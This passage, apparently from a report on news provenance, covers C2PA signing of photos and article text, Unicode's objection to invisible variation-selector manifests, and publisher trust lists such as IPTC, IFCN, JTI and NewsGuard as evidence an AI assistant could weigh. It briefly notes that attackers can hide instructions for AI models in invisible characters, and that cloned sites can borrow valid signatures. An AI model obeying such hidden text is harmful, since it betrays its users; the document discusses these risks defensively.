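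Enforcing a trust list would have stopped the Leica forgery, because no recognised issuer had vouched for the key, but not the Nikon forgery, which had a genuine certificate. Stopping that one would have required a more secure camera, or revoking the certificate and having verification programs check for the revocation.

One of the main drafters of the standard told the World Privacy Forum that most such forgeries exposed faults in products, not in the specification. That fairly describes both cases, but a product fault can still lead a picture editor's checking tool to accept a forgery. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis of the specifications, calls C2PA a promising idea that people should not yet rely on for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The conformance programme could catch some product faults before they reach customers, if its tests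 include features as obscure as multiple exposure.

Apple (2026) took another approach in September 2026 with Reference Image, an optional camera mode in the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the camera's sensor signs the raw data before it leaves the hardware, and that Apple's servers later check the signature and turn the data into a viewable picture. This should block Horshack's method, because a picture loaded from a memory card never passes through the sensor. Someone could still photograph a fake shown on a high-quality screen. Apple runs a separate fraud check on the sensor data, but its technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for photographs of screens.

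### Whether readers trust labelled pictures

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on readers. In October and November 2024, 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway viewed mock-ups of news articles on a phone screen. Each person saw three articles from an outlet with high public trust in their country and three from one with low trust. In the UK, these were BBC News and *The Sun*.

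For each outlet, participants were randomly assigned to see pictures with no C2PA label or with one of three labels beneath them. The first label showed only the Content Credentials logo. The second added the picture's source, date and location, and the third also described how the outlet had verified and edited the picture. Participants then rated the outlet and its pictures on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings without a label and the change with each label.

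| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its pictures | Transparency about the pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.91 | 4.06 | 3.12 |
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

Half a point is a useful gain for a caption under a picture, given that outlets with high public trust scored only about one point above the others. The logo alone raised trust little, and in the US it did not raise it at all. Low-trust outlets gained slightly more than high-trust ones, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. Age, sex and politics did not significantly change the labels' effect.

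These are probably upper limits for a real website, because Trattner and colleagues' mock-ups made the picture and its label prominent, whereas news organisations have preferred small labels that readers have to click. The label accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each person's trust ratings.

The experiment measured whether labels raise trust, not whether people trust the right pictures. Every picture was a real editorial or stock photograph, but the researchers made up any details they could not find and used standard placeholder text for the editing history. Participants still rated the outlets higher. A partisan site posing as a local newspaper could therefore expect a similar benefit from a detailed label, even if the details were inaccurate.

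Earlier work had mixed results. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), participants viewed the same posts in a mock social media feed, first without C2PA information and then with it. According to Trattner's team, the information helped people spot manipulated content but also lowered their trust in some credible sources. In BBC research that had not been peer reviewed, 83% of participants said the credentials increased their trust.

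Labels do little if readers don't notice or remember them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image, some with a credit or label and some without. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed a picture was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the picture was real. Labelling the AI images narrowed this gap somewhat but did little to correct people's mistakes about where the pictures came from.

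### The risk to photographers and sources

Recording who took a picture, where and with what device can put people in danger. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, wants cameras to be able to prove that a picture is real, but argues that this proof should not depend on the photographer's identity. WITNESS began building its own secure camera tools about 15 years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Gregory also worked on C2PA's own study of the harms it might cause.

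According to the World Privacy Forum, that study warns that if governments issued signing certificates to all their citizens, they could use the certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists. It also acknowledges that a camera or program might add sensitive information automatically. A specialist who had tried C2PA during an election observation mission told the Forum that the metadata could identify a particular phone and its owner.

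The standard addresses privacy in three main ways. It calls for camera and software makers to let people choose whether to record personal details. It allows later users to redact some assertions, such as the location. Only an optional extension covers personal identity, so a manifest need not name the photographer.

The Forum describes gaps in these protections. Nobody can redact the list of editing actions, because C2PA considers it essential to the picture's history. A redaction also leaves a note that something is missing, which often identifies the kind of information removed. A government could therefore tell that a picture had included a location before the photographer removed it. And C2PA can recommend that companies offer a choice but can't make them do so.

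If credentials became common and people came to distrust every unsigned picture, a photographer hiding from the police would also have to choose between safety and being believed. The trust experiment suggests a similar conflict, since the labels that raised trust most displayed details such as the photographer, date and location. News organisations have not settled how to handle this. IPTC still listed the protection of sources among the open questions at an earlier summit in Bergen in September 2025.

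Apple's design avoids part of the conflict. Gregory notes that every finished Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't reveal which phone took the picture, and the check doesn't require the location.

### What an assistant could use

Text extraction discards a picture's credentials, so an assistant's software would have to download the picture file, check its manifest before resizing it, and give the model the result in words, such as "Photograph, camera signature valid, 2 March 2026, cropped". C2PA (2025) describes credentials as a complement to fact-checking and forensic tools, and the Center for Information Technology Policy's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) advises journalists not to treat such tools as final judges of what is real. The assistant would weigh the manifest result alongside other evidence.

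Content Credentials would be most useful when someone asks about the picture itself. People often present old pictures as new, and a trusted timestamp from an independent service can expose this by proving that the file existed on an earlier date. The false posts about the school in Minab made the opposite claim, that new footage came from old attacks. Such a timestamp can't refute this, because it shows only the latest date the footage could have been recorded. A camera's clock is weak evidence too, since its owner can often change it. Apple's Reference Image includes a signed earliest time as well as a latest one, so it could settle such a dispute about a photograph.

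For most other questions, credentials would be of very little use to the assistant. The resident of Northport wants to know about lead in the water, and a signed photograph of a technician with a bottle doesn't show what the laboratory found. The signature also covers only the picture, not the article around it. Someone who cloned the *Gazette*'s site could copy the photograph with its credentials intact and put it above a false story about poisoned water. An assistant that trusted the page because of the valid signature would make the forgery more convincing, much as participants in the trust experiment rated a whole outlet higher because of a label under a picture.

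## Signing articles and web pages

To protect its story as well as the photograph above it, the *Gazette* would have to sign the text. The C2PA standard now has methods for this. How much they add depends on what information an assistant already gets from HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections.

### What HTTPS proves when an assistant fetches a page

Suppose an assistant's software opens the *Gazette*'s report on the water tests at northportgazette.example. The server sends a certificate for that domain and proves that it holds the matching secret key, and the software checks the certificate's issuer against its trust list. The two machines then set up shared temporary keys. The server uses these keys to make a code for each piece of the page and sends the two together. If somebody changes the piece on the way, the code no longer matches.

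If everything matches, the page came from whoever controls northportgazette.example, and nobody altered it in transit. This is often enough for the assistant, even if the article isn't signed. As with the cloned Dunelm shop, software with a record of the publisher's real domain can reject a clone because the forger can't get a certificate for that domain.

But this proof lasts only as long as the connection. Both machines hold the temporary keys, so the assistant's software could have made the same codes itself. A recording of the exchange therefore wouldn't prove the page's origin to anyone else. Once a crawler has put the page in an index, the only evidence of its origin is the index owner's record.

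HTTPS also doesn't protect the page before it leaves the server. If an intruder gets into the publishing system and changes "below the limit" to "above the limit", the false version arrives with a valid certificate. A signature on the article would expose the change if the *Gazette* keeps its signing key on a different machine.

| What the assistant has | What HTTPS proves | What a signature on the article could add |
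| --- | --- | --- |
| The page on the *Gazette*'s site | It came from the *Gazette*'s domain | The publisher's legal name, and a warning if an intruder changed the text |
| A copy on a news portal | It came from the portal's domain | Proof that the *Gazette* signed this text |
| A search index's stored copy | Nothing the assistant can check later | The same proof as on the day of publication |
| Two versions from different months | Both came from the *Gazette*'s domain | A record of which version replaced the other |
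| One passage cut from a stored copy | Nothing the assistant can check later | Nothing, without extra steps |

Signatures would therefore be most useful when an article has left its publisher's site. C2PA's methods for text differ greatly in how well they survive that move.

### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

Version 2.4 of the standard has separate methods for web pages, for text files with a fixed format, and for plain text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers all three. Encypher sells text signing and helped write this part of the standard.

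For a web page, the publisher can put the manifest in the head of the HTML file, which holds information about the page, or put a link there to a manifest stored elsewhere. The standard prefers the link, according to writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a software library for this method. It takes one line:

```
<link rel="c2pa-manifest" href="https://northportgazette.example/lead-check.c2pa">
```

If the page links to a separate manifest, the hash covers the whole file, including the link, so pointing the link at a different manifest breaks the match. If the manifest is inside the page, the hash covers everything except the manifest. A page can have only one manifest, and a checking program must reject a page with two.

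Hashing the whole file makes the method fragile. writerslogic warns that any change to the HTML breaks the match, even if a formatter only changes the style of quotation marks or removes extra spaces. A site that inserts a different advertisement for each visitor would also break the match, unless it signed every version separately. The publisher has to sign the page after every program has finished changing it.

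A news portal that republishes the article puts the text in a page with its own menus and layout, so the *Gazette*'s hash can't match. The HTML method therefore works best on the publisher's own site, where HTTPS already provides most of the proof an assistant needs. It could still help with stored copies if the index keeps each file exactly as the server sent it.

For source code, subtitles and similar files, the publisher can put the manifest, or a link to it, in a comment, a part of the file that programs skip. *c2pa-structured-text*, another library, lists the comment style for each type of file. In Markdown, a simple format for writing web text, the comment looks like this:

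```
<!-- -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://northportgazette.example/lead-check.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST----- -->
```

This hash also depends on the file's exact bytes. News articles rarely reach an assistant in such files, though a broadcaster could use the method to sign its subtitles.

Plain text has no head or comments to hold the manifest, so a signing program turns each byte of the manifest into an invisible character and adds these characters after the last word. They are variation selectors from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* explains that a selector normally follows a visible character and requests a particular form of it, such as ≠ with a vertical slash. Software that doesn't support the combination shows the ordinary character and leaves the selector invisible.

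A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and Unicode has 256 variation selectors, so each byte gets its own. Bytes 0 to 15 use the characters U+FE00 to U+FE0F, and bytes 16 to 255 use U+E0100 to U+E01EF. (The digits after "U+" are hexadecimal, meaning that they count in sixteens.) Every embedded manifest begins with the letters "C2PATXT", a zero and a version number, currently 1. Two of these bytes convert as follows:

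- Computers store the letter C as 67. The program subtracts the 16 values in the short range, which leaves 51, and goes 51 places past U+E0100. In hexadecimal 51 is 33, so C becomes U+E0133.
- The version number, 1, falls in the short range. One place past U+FE00 is U+FE01.

A checking program reverses the conversion to recover the manifest. It then removes the invisible characters and puts the remaining text into a standard form before computing the hash, because programs can store "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library for this method, this lets the signature survive copying and pasting between programs. Someone who copies only the first three paragraphs does not copy the manifest.

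Of the three methods, only this one could easily stay with an article copied to another website. But the specification says to use it only where no other method is feasible, and the people who maintain Unicode object to it.

### The objection from Unicode

In January, Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) argued in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA's method uses valid characters in a way the Unicode Standard doesn't permit. A variation selector is supposed to modify the character before it, and only in combinations that Unicode has listed. C2PA's method strings selectors together to store unrelated data. They acknowledged that the standard's section on variation selectors did not explicitly mention conformance, so C2PA could easily have missed the rule.

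Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several schemes for putting information into invisible characters, including characters for marking a text's language and for attaching annotations. Its reviewers cited this history in response to a 2025 proposal for two new characters that would declare the use of AI. They warned that such characters can disrupt searching and the way software shapes letters on the screen. Constable and Hadley conceded that this warning would probably not have been an adequate answer to C2PA, because C2PA's method is unlikely to affect searching or letter shaping.

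Unicode's technical committee discussed the matter the following week. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record concerns about fragility, security and conformance, and the point that text with embedded metadata is inherently structured data. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and asked a member to clarify which uses of variation selectors break the rules.

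*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposed stricter definitions for security reasons, because attackers can use invisible characters to hide instructions for an AI model. A variation sequence would consist of exactly one suitable visible character and one selector. Any other selector would be "misplaced", and software should display it as a missing character, usually an empty box.

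By this definition, every selector in a C2PA manifest is misplaced, including the first, because it comes after an invisible character. Software that followed the proposal could show thousands of empty boxes at the end of a signed article.

In April, the committee adopted formal definitions for Unicode 18.0, based on a revised version of the proposal. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Davis wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible. Scherer replied that earlier drafts with stronger language had failed to win agreement because they raised too many awkward cases. The Consortium's *The Unicode® Standard* (2026) gives 16 September as the release date for Unicode 18.0, and its draft release page, *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), lists new requirements for the use of variation selectors among the changes.

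Constable and Hadley criticised version 2.3 of C2PA's standard. C2PA does not seem to have published a reply, and version 2.4 kept the method. Checking programs can still read the characters, so Unicode's decision doesn't invalidate any signature. But it gives developers a better reason to remove the characters, which leaves an article unsigned. AI companies have the strongest reason, since they want to keep hidden instructions away from their models.

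### The proposed WordPress feature

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed articles. IPTC's monthly scan of news sites covers credentials on pictures but not on article text.

The most ambitious plan so far is a feature for WordPress, the publishing software that many fact-checkers use. In March 2026 the chief executive of Encypher, who also co-chairs C2PA's text task force, offered the code in *feat* (erik-sv, 2026), a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub. The feature would use the invisible method to sign each post on publication and after every edit. Each new manifest would refer to the previous one, giving readers a record of the article's versions.

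A WordPress reviewer ran the code through the AI coding tool Codex, which found a serious flaw. The feature reported an article as verified if the hash of its text appeared anywhere in the manifest, without checking the signature, so a forger could have made a fake manifest that passed. A later version added a signature check.

The same reviewer then noticed that requests from the plugin's other AI features had grown from about 800 input tokens to about 90,000, because the plugin was sending the invisible characters to the model along with the article. erik-sv then moved the characters out of the stored article, so that WordPress adds them only when it displays the page. That protects other plugins, but an assistant that fetches the displayed page still receives the characters, and its software has to remove them before the model reads the text.

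The developers also had to decide whose name the signature should carry. Under the proposal, a site can sign with a key it makes itself, but no recognised issuer vouches for that key. A publisher can instead get a certificate in its own name, though one WordPress maintainer considered this unrealistic for a large share of sites. The third option is a central WordPress service that signs for everyone. The maintainer favoured this as the default, with individual certificates for publishers that want them.

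A signature from the central service would show that someone published the article through WordPress, but not who. If the *Gazette* and its clone both used WordPress, both could get a signature. HTTPS would distinguish them better, because it at least identifies the domain.

The WordPress team postponed the feature several times, and on 18 May it moved the proposal from version 1.0.0 to an unspecified future release.

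### A signed article in five passages

Suppose the *Gazette* gets a certificate in its own name and signs a 1,000-word article using the HTML method. An assistant's software fetches the page, strips it to plain text and cuts the text into five 200-word passages. The retrieval system picks passage 3, and a program tries to check the *Gazette*'s signature against it. The table shows the first four digits of invented fingerprints. The signed fingerprint begins with 7c1e.

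| What the program hashes | Fingerprint | Match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The HTML file as the server sent it | 7c1e... | Yes |
| The whole article as plain text | b204... | No |
| Passage 3 (words 401 to 600) | e95a... | No |

The match fails as soon as the extractor removes the HTML, before the text is split into passages. Passage 3 can't match either, because it lacks the other 800 words.

With the invisible method, the whole plain text would still match its signature if the extractor preserved every character. Cutting the text into passages would then break the signature in a more confusing way. The manifest comes after the last word, so passages 1 to 4 would look unsigned. Passage 5 would contain the *Gazette*'s manifest but only a fifth of the words it covers, so a checking program would report that someone had altered the article.

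Many systems split text by token count and might split the manifest as well. In the WordPress case, the invisible characters added about 89,000 tokens, enough to fill 87 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

The simplest solution is still to check the signature before extraction and store a record of the result ("signed by Northport Gazette Ltd, unchanged") with each of the five passages. The *Gazette* doesn't have to do anything more. But a company that buys passages from someone else's index would have to trust the index owner's record, unless it got the original file too. The software must also keep the record separate from the passage's text, because a forger can type "signed by Northport Gazette Ltd" into a false article.

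Alternatively, the *Gazette* could make each passage checkable by itself. C2PA's guidance describes something similar for video, where a file can have a separate hash for each fragment so that a program can check one fragment without downloading the rest. The three text methods each use one hash for the whole document, but a publisher could in principle do the same with paragraphs:

1. The *Gazette* divides the article into 20 numbered paragraphs and computes a fingerprint for each. With SHA-256, the hash function C2PA recommends, a fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so the list takes 640 bytes plus the numbering.
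2. It signs the list once.
3. The retrieval system sends the signed list along with a passage made up of paragraphs 9 to 12.
4. The checking program computes the fingerprints of those four paragraphs, compares them with entries 9 to 12, and checks the signature on the list.

This works only if the retrieval system splits articles only between paragraphs and its extractor reproduces each paragraph exactly. If a passage started in the middle of paragraph 9, the program could not verify that part. The *Gazette* could sign each sentence instead, but the list would grow and the extractor would still have to copy the text exactly. AI companies would have to change their software either way, so checking the whole file first looks much more practical.

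Even a correctly attributed passage can mislead. If paragraphs 9 to 12 repeated Councillor Brandt's claim about lead and the refutation came in paragraph 13, a model given only the first four would receive the false claim with proof that it came from the *Gazette*.

### Marking text as AI-made

Constable and Hadley suggested that C2PA's urgency about text might come partly from Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, although in November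 2025 the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks. In January it was also unclear whether the marking duty covered plain text, and Microsoft planned to argue that it should not.

Such a mark shows how someone produced a text but, unlike a publisher's signature, not who vouches for it. If a forger writes a false report about poisoned water without AI, the report will carry no mark. The *Gazette* might use an AI model to translate its genuine report into Polish, and the translation could carry a mark. An assistant that distrusted marked text would then reject the true report and accept the false one.

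A C2PA manifest can record both that an AI model generated the content and who signed it. But if the AI company signs the text when its model generates it, the certificate identifies the AI company, so the *Gazette* would still have to add its own signature to prove that it published the translation.

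## Lists and ratings of trustworthy publishers

Suppose the *Gazette* signs its report and the Polish translation, and an assistant's software confirms that Northport Gazette Ltd published both. A reader in Warsaw has never heard of the paper, so someone still has to judge how trustworthy the publisher is.

Four schemes help identify trustworthy publishers. IPTC, the news industry's metadata body, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has checked. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) audits fact-checkers against a code of principles. Outside firms certify newsrooms' working practices under the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders launched in 2019. NewsGuard, the company that audited chatbots' election answers, pays journalists to score websites out of 100.

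### IPTC's list of verified names

When IPTC (2024) launched its Verified News Publishers List, it stressed that the list checks identity, not trustworthiness. IPTC confirms that an applicant is the news organisation it claims to be and issues a credential that lasts a year. A commercial certificate issuer checks that the organisation exists and that the person applying acts for it. IPTC (2026) puts the price of a certificate at hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects publishers to spend more than that on adding signing to their systems.

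Some of the rules make impersonation harder. Under the certificate policy that IPTC (2026) updated in November, no two organisations on the list can have certificates with the same common name. A second "Northport Gazette" therefore couldn't join, though "Northport Gazette News" could still apply. The policy also rules out any certificate that a supplier uses to sign for several publishers, so the central signing service proposed for WordPress would not get a site onto the list.

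Under its credential policy, IPTC (2024) acts if a publisher's details turn out to be false or if somebody else is using the publisher's key, and it normally allows up to 30 days to fix the problem. It does not revoke certificates for editorial reasons. Expired certificates stay on the list so that programs can still check old content, and revoked ones may stay too. Software that only checks whether a certificate is on the list could therefore accept a picture signed with a stolen key. It must also check for revocation, which the checking tools in the Nikon case did not do by default.

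Programs can download the list in two standard formats. The Creator Assertions Working Group, which wrote the identity extension to C2PA, requires every program that follows its specification to support the list. The list complements C2PA's own trust list, which covers cameras and software. But IPTC names only eight publishers on the list's page: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and Ireland's RTÉ. IPTC also says in its outline of the process that publishers sign only images and video for now, so the list doesn't help an assistant reading the text of an article.

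### Audits of how a newsroom works

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) introduced its code in 2016. Signatories commit to nonpartisanship, clear sourcing, transparent funding, a public methodology and an open corrections policy. An outside assessor examines each application, and the IFCN publishes both the application and the assessor's recommendations, so anyone can see why an organisation was accepted (IFCN, 2018). The independent members of the IFCN's advisory board don't vote on applications, according to its transparency statement, so fact-checkers presumably judge their peers.

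*As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*, a Poynter article from June 2025, counts 182 verified organisations in 57 countries. The IFCN reviewed 226 applications in 2024, including 165 renewals, and certified 116. A review took about six months on average, down from as long as ten, and for a small newsroom the wait may be a bigger burden than any fee. Signatories usually lose the badge at renewal. Those that have renewed five times now face a review only every two years, so a long-standing signatory's standards could decline for some time before an assessor looked at it again.

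The IFCN's list consists of web pages written for people, although a developer could easily turn them into a list of domains.

The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) is open to news outlets of all kinds. Its standard, which the European Committee for Standardization published, starts with a declaration on ethical journalism and then requires an outlet to meet clauses on its editorial mission, owners, management, income and accountability to the public. According to JTI's *Compliance Guide*, the outlet assesses itself, publishes the result as a transparency report, and engages an outside certifier. The outlet pays for the certification itself or gets a JTI grant.

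An outlet that pays its own certifier creates the same conflict of interest as a company that pays its own auditor. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) uses a complaints procedure as its safeguard. On a sample certificate issued through the Alliance for Audited Media, JTI tells readers to complain first to the outlet, then to the certifier, and to the accreditation body if the complaint is about the certifier. The certificate also describes JTI's criteria as machine-readable. A program that received an outlet's answers in this form could learn who owns the outlet without interpreting an "About" page.

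### NewsGuard's scores

NewsGuard's staff rate sites whether or not the owners want a rating. They give each site a score and a written "Nutrition Label" with the reasons. The Russian state news agency TASS scores 15 out of 100, partly for publishing false or egregiously misleading propaganda. In its marketing, NewsGuard (2026) says that its browser extension covers more than 13,000 news and information sites, and that its wider database covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of engagement. Readers pay $4.95 a month for the extension, and businesses buy the data to use in their software.

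In May 2026 NewsGuard upgraded its browser extension to show scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The scores do not change the answer. In NewsGuard's own example, ChatGPT relied on TASS for an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the subscriber saw TASS's score of 15 next to the citation. Such warnings help subscribers who notice them, but most people who use these assistants will never see them.

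The announcement also says that the leading chatbots repeat false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news topics. NewsGuard chose the claims and sells a remedy, so the figure is not a neutral estimate of how often chatbots are wrong. The announcement gives no evidence that showing readers the scores makes them believe fewer falsehoods.

### Who uses the lists

There is little public evidence that AI companies use any of the four. NewsGuard's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI or Google having a role in the extension, so "works inside ChatGPT" isn't evidence that OpenAI has adopted it. Reporters Without Borders has been asking companies to adopt JTI rather than reporting that they have. InPublishing quotes the organisation's appeal to advertisers and technology platforms to integrate JTI into their products, and Agence France-Presse, ARTE and Radio France were among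 the signatories of Reporters Without Borders' *Open letter to tech giants* (2025).

The IFCN's code has had the most practical influence, though not on AI answers. Google at first relied on it to decide who could submit fact checks through its markup form. Many signatories also joined Meta's fact-checking programme. Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 participating projects, about a third of the world's active fact-checking projects. Almost two thirds of respondents to an IFCN survey took part in the programme, and Meta supplied about 45% of their revenue on average. Meta's use of fact-checkers' work on its own platforms shows that a large company can build on such a code, but also that the vetted organisations can become very dependent on one customer.

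None of the four organisations seems to have published a test of whether its list makes AI answers more accurate. A developer could run one fairly easily, because Anthropic's search tool already accepts a list of permitted domains. They could ask the same questions with and without a list of JTI-certified sites, and have people grade the answers without knowing which ones used the list.

### A partisan site and an honest mistake

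The table gives the likely results under each scheme for two hypothetical cases. In the first, a political group owns a site called the *Northport Voice* and says so on every page. The site's stories are accurate, but they all favour one candidate for mayor. In the second, the *Gazette*, which is in good standing with all four organisations, wrongly reports that the water is safe after the laboratory mixes up its samples, and corrects the article two days later.

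| Scheme | The openly partisan *Voice* | The *Gazette*'s mistaken article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPTC's list | Could qualify, because IPTC doesn't judge editorial position | Signature stays valid and the listing doesn't change |
| IFCN code | Fails on nonpartisanship | No change if the *Gazette* corrects the article openly |
| JTI | Does well on disclosing its owner, less clearly on editorial independence | No change if the *Gazette* follows its corrections procedure |
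| NewsGuard | Depends on its analysts, who could explain the ownership in the label | One corrected error would probably change the score little or not at all |

The *Voice*'s stories are accurate, so it isn't obvious that an assistant should reject the site, but the reader should know who publishes it. JTI's disclosures would be more useful than a bare score, because an assistant could use them to tell the reader that a political group owns the site. From a score of 70 alone, the reader could not tell whether the site had hidden its owner or published false stories. If the assistant used NewsGuard's data, it would do better to pass on the label's reasons along with the score.

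All four schemes fail on the *Gazette*'s error in the same way, because for two days the false article comes from a publisher with excellent standing. Removing a newspaper for every mistake would soon empty the lists, so this isn't really a defect in them, but it does make a publisher's rating weak evidence about any one sentence.

NewsGuard sells a separate feed covering more than 60,000 instances of false claims spreading online. The feed tracks claims rather than publishers, so it could in principle flag an error in a reputable newspaper. But NewsGuard's analysts would first have to notice the error, even if it were as local as a mistake about one town's water.

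### The US government and NewsGuard

NewsGuard's scores have drawn the most political opposition, probably because the company can publicly give a publisher a low score without its consent. In November 2024 Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The same month Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, wrote that it had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In December he added that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* also reports the company's reply that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low scores.

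Neither side's argument shows whether NewsGuard's scores are fair. Scores biased towards the left or the right could still draw complaints from both. Counting the low scores on each side wouldn't resolve the question either, just as raw counts didn't resolve the argument over Google's Reviewed Claims panel. A better test would give raters with different politics the same random sample of sites, have them apply NewsGuard's criteria without seeing its scores, and compare the results.

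In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018, including its methods, journalistic materials and communications. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* describes the purpose as investigating whether companies had colluded to withhold advertising from publishers. The FTC also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary firmly on NewsGuard's side, blames the FTC's actions on the conservative broadcaster Newsmax's unhappiness with its score.

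NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before suing the FTC in February 2026. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) alleges that the merger condition is a blacklist and that the investigation is retaliation for its journalism. According to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026), the FTC responded that NewsGuard could not show retaliation and had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks.

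In April the FTC dropped its demand for records because a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made it unnecessary. Under the settlement, these companies may not use views on journalistic standards or the accuracy of news reporting to decide where advertisers' money goes, unless the advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard said the settlement made things worse because it now stood to lose business from all of them. Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. NewsGuard's lawyer said she refused because the company had not shown irreparable harm.

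NewsGuard appealed immediately. The appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

In a similar case in August 2025, another judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, had blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that had reported critically on advertising on X. MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says* reports that the judge found the group would probably prove "retaliatory animus". Friedrich's ruling doesn't contradict this if it was based on the question of harm, as NewsGuard's lawyer said. A win for NewsGuard wouldn't show that its scores are fair, because the US constitution also protects biased opinions.

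The settlement binds advertising companies and has no terms about AI. But an AI company thinking of building NewsGuard's scores into its search would have to consider whether it would be the next target. Letting each user choose a rating service looks safer, since the settlement allows advertisers to explicitly ask for such ratings. The browser extension already works this way, but it reaches only the people who choose it.

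### Publishers that no list covers

All eight publishers that IPTC names are European or Canadian. Under its 2024 credential policy, applications were not fully open, IPTC members might find it easier to prove their identity, and IPTC would consider whether a listed publisher already served the applicant's market. A small paper in a country with a listed national broadcaster could therefore have to wait. IPTC says this is a phased start. In *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* (Quinn, 2025), its managing director listed working out how to handle more publishers among the next steps. By July 2026, publishers could apply through a short form, but IPTC still had to approve each applicant.

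The other process-based schemes reach further. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) paused new memberships after a record 61 applications in 2023, but Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checker, reported that it was accepting them again in January 2024. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) has certified Radio Taiwan International, Radio NV in Ukraine, Nature News in Nigeria and Ecuador Chequea, and its grants partly answer the objection about cost. The grants don't help outlets for which disclosure is dangerous. JTI argues that the public will trust outlets more if they are open about their owners and income, but a newsroom in exile that names its backers could expose them to the government it reports on.

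A government might put pressure on an organisation that compiles a list of trustworthy publishers. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025, nearly three in ten organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities. If an AI assistant relied on one list, officials would need to pressure only one organisation to influence it. Using several lists would reduce that risk, but someone at the AI company would then have to decide what to do when the lists disagreed.

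NewsGuard rates sites without requiring publishers to apply, which spares them the paperwork. But covering 95% of engagement can still mean missing most small sites, and answering a question about Northport's water depends on small sites. The *Gazette* might have no score, and a clone registered last week would have none either, so the ratings might not distinguish the two.

An assistant therefore needs a rule for publishers that are on no list. Ignoring them would exclude the *Gazette* along with the clone, and treating them as neutral would admit both. As a compromise, the assistant could use the lists only when sources conflict, and then prefer the listed publisher. This would help with a well-covered election, but it would not have helped with Germain's hot-dog championship in its first hours, when no listed publisher had covered the subject.

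## Why some web standards spread and others were abandoned

Signatures, claim markup and lists of vetted publishers require publishers to do extra work, mostly for the benefit of other people's software. Website owners have been asked to do similar work several times since the 1990s. Search engines eventually stopped using the keywords tag, Google Authorship and the star ratings that businesses gave themselves. But HTTPS, email authentication and ads.txt (a file naming the companies that may sell a site's advertising) became routine.

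### Keywords and review stars

The keywords tag was a hidden line in a page's source code, listing words that the owner thought described the page. The *Gazette* might have written:

```
<meta name="keywords" content="Northport, local news, water quality">
```

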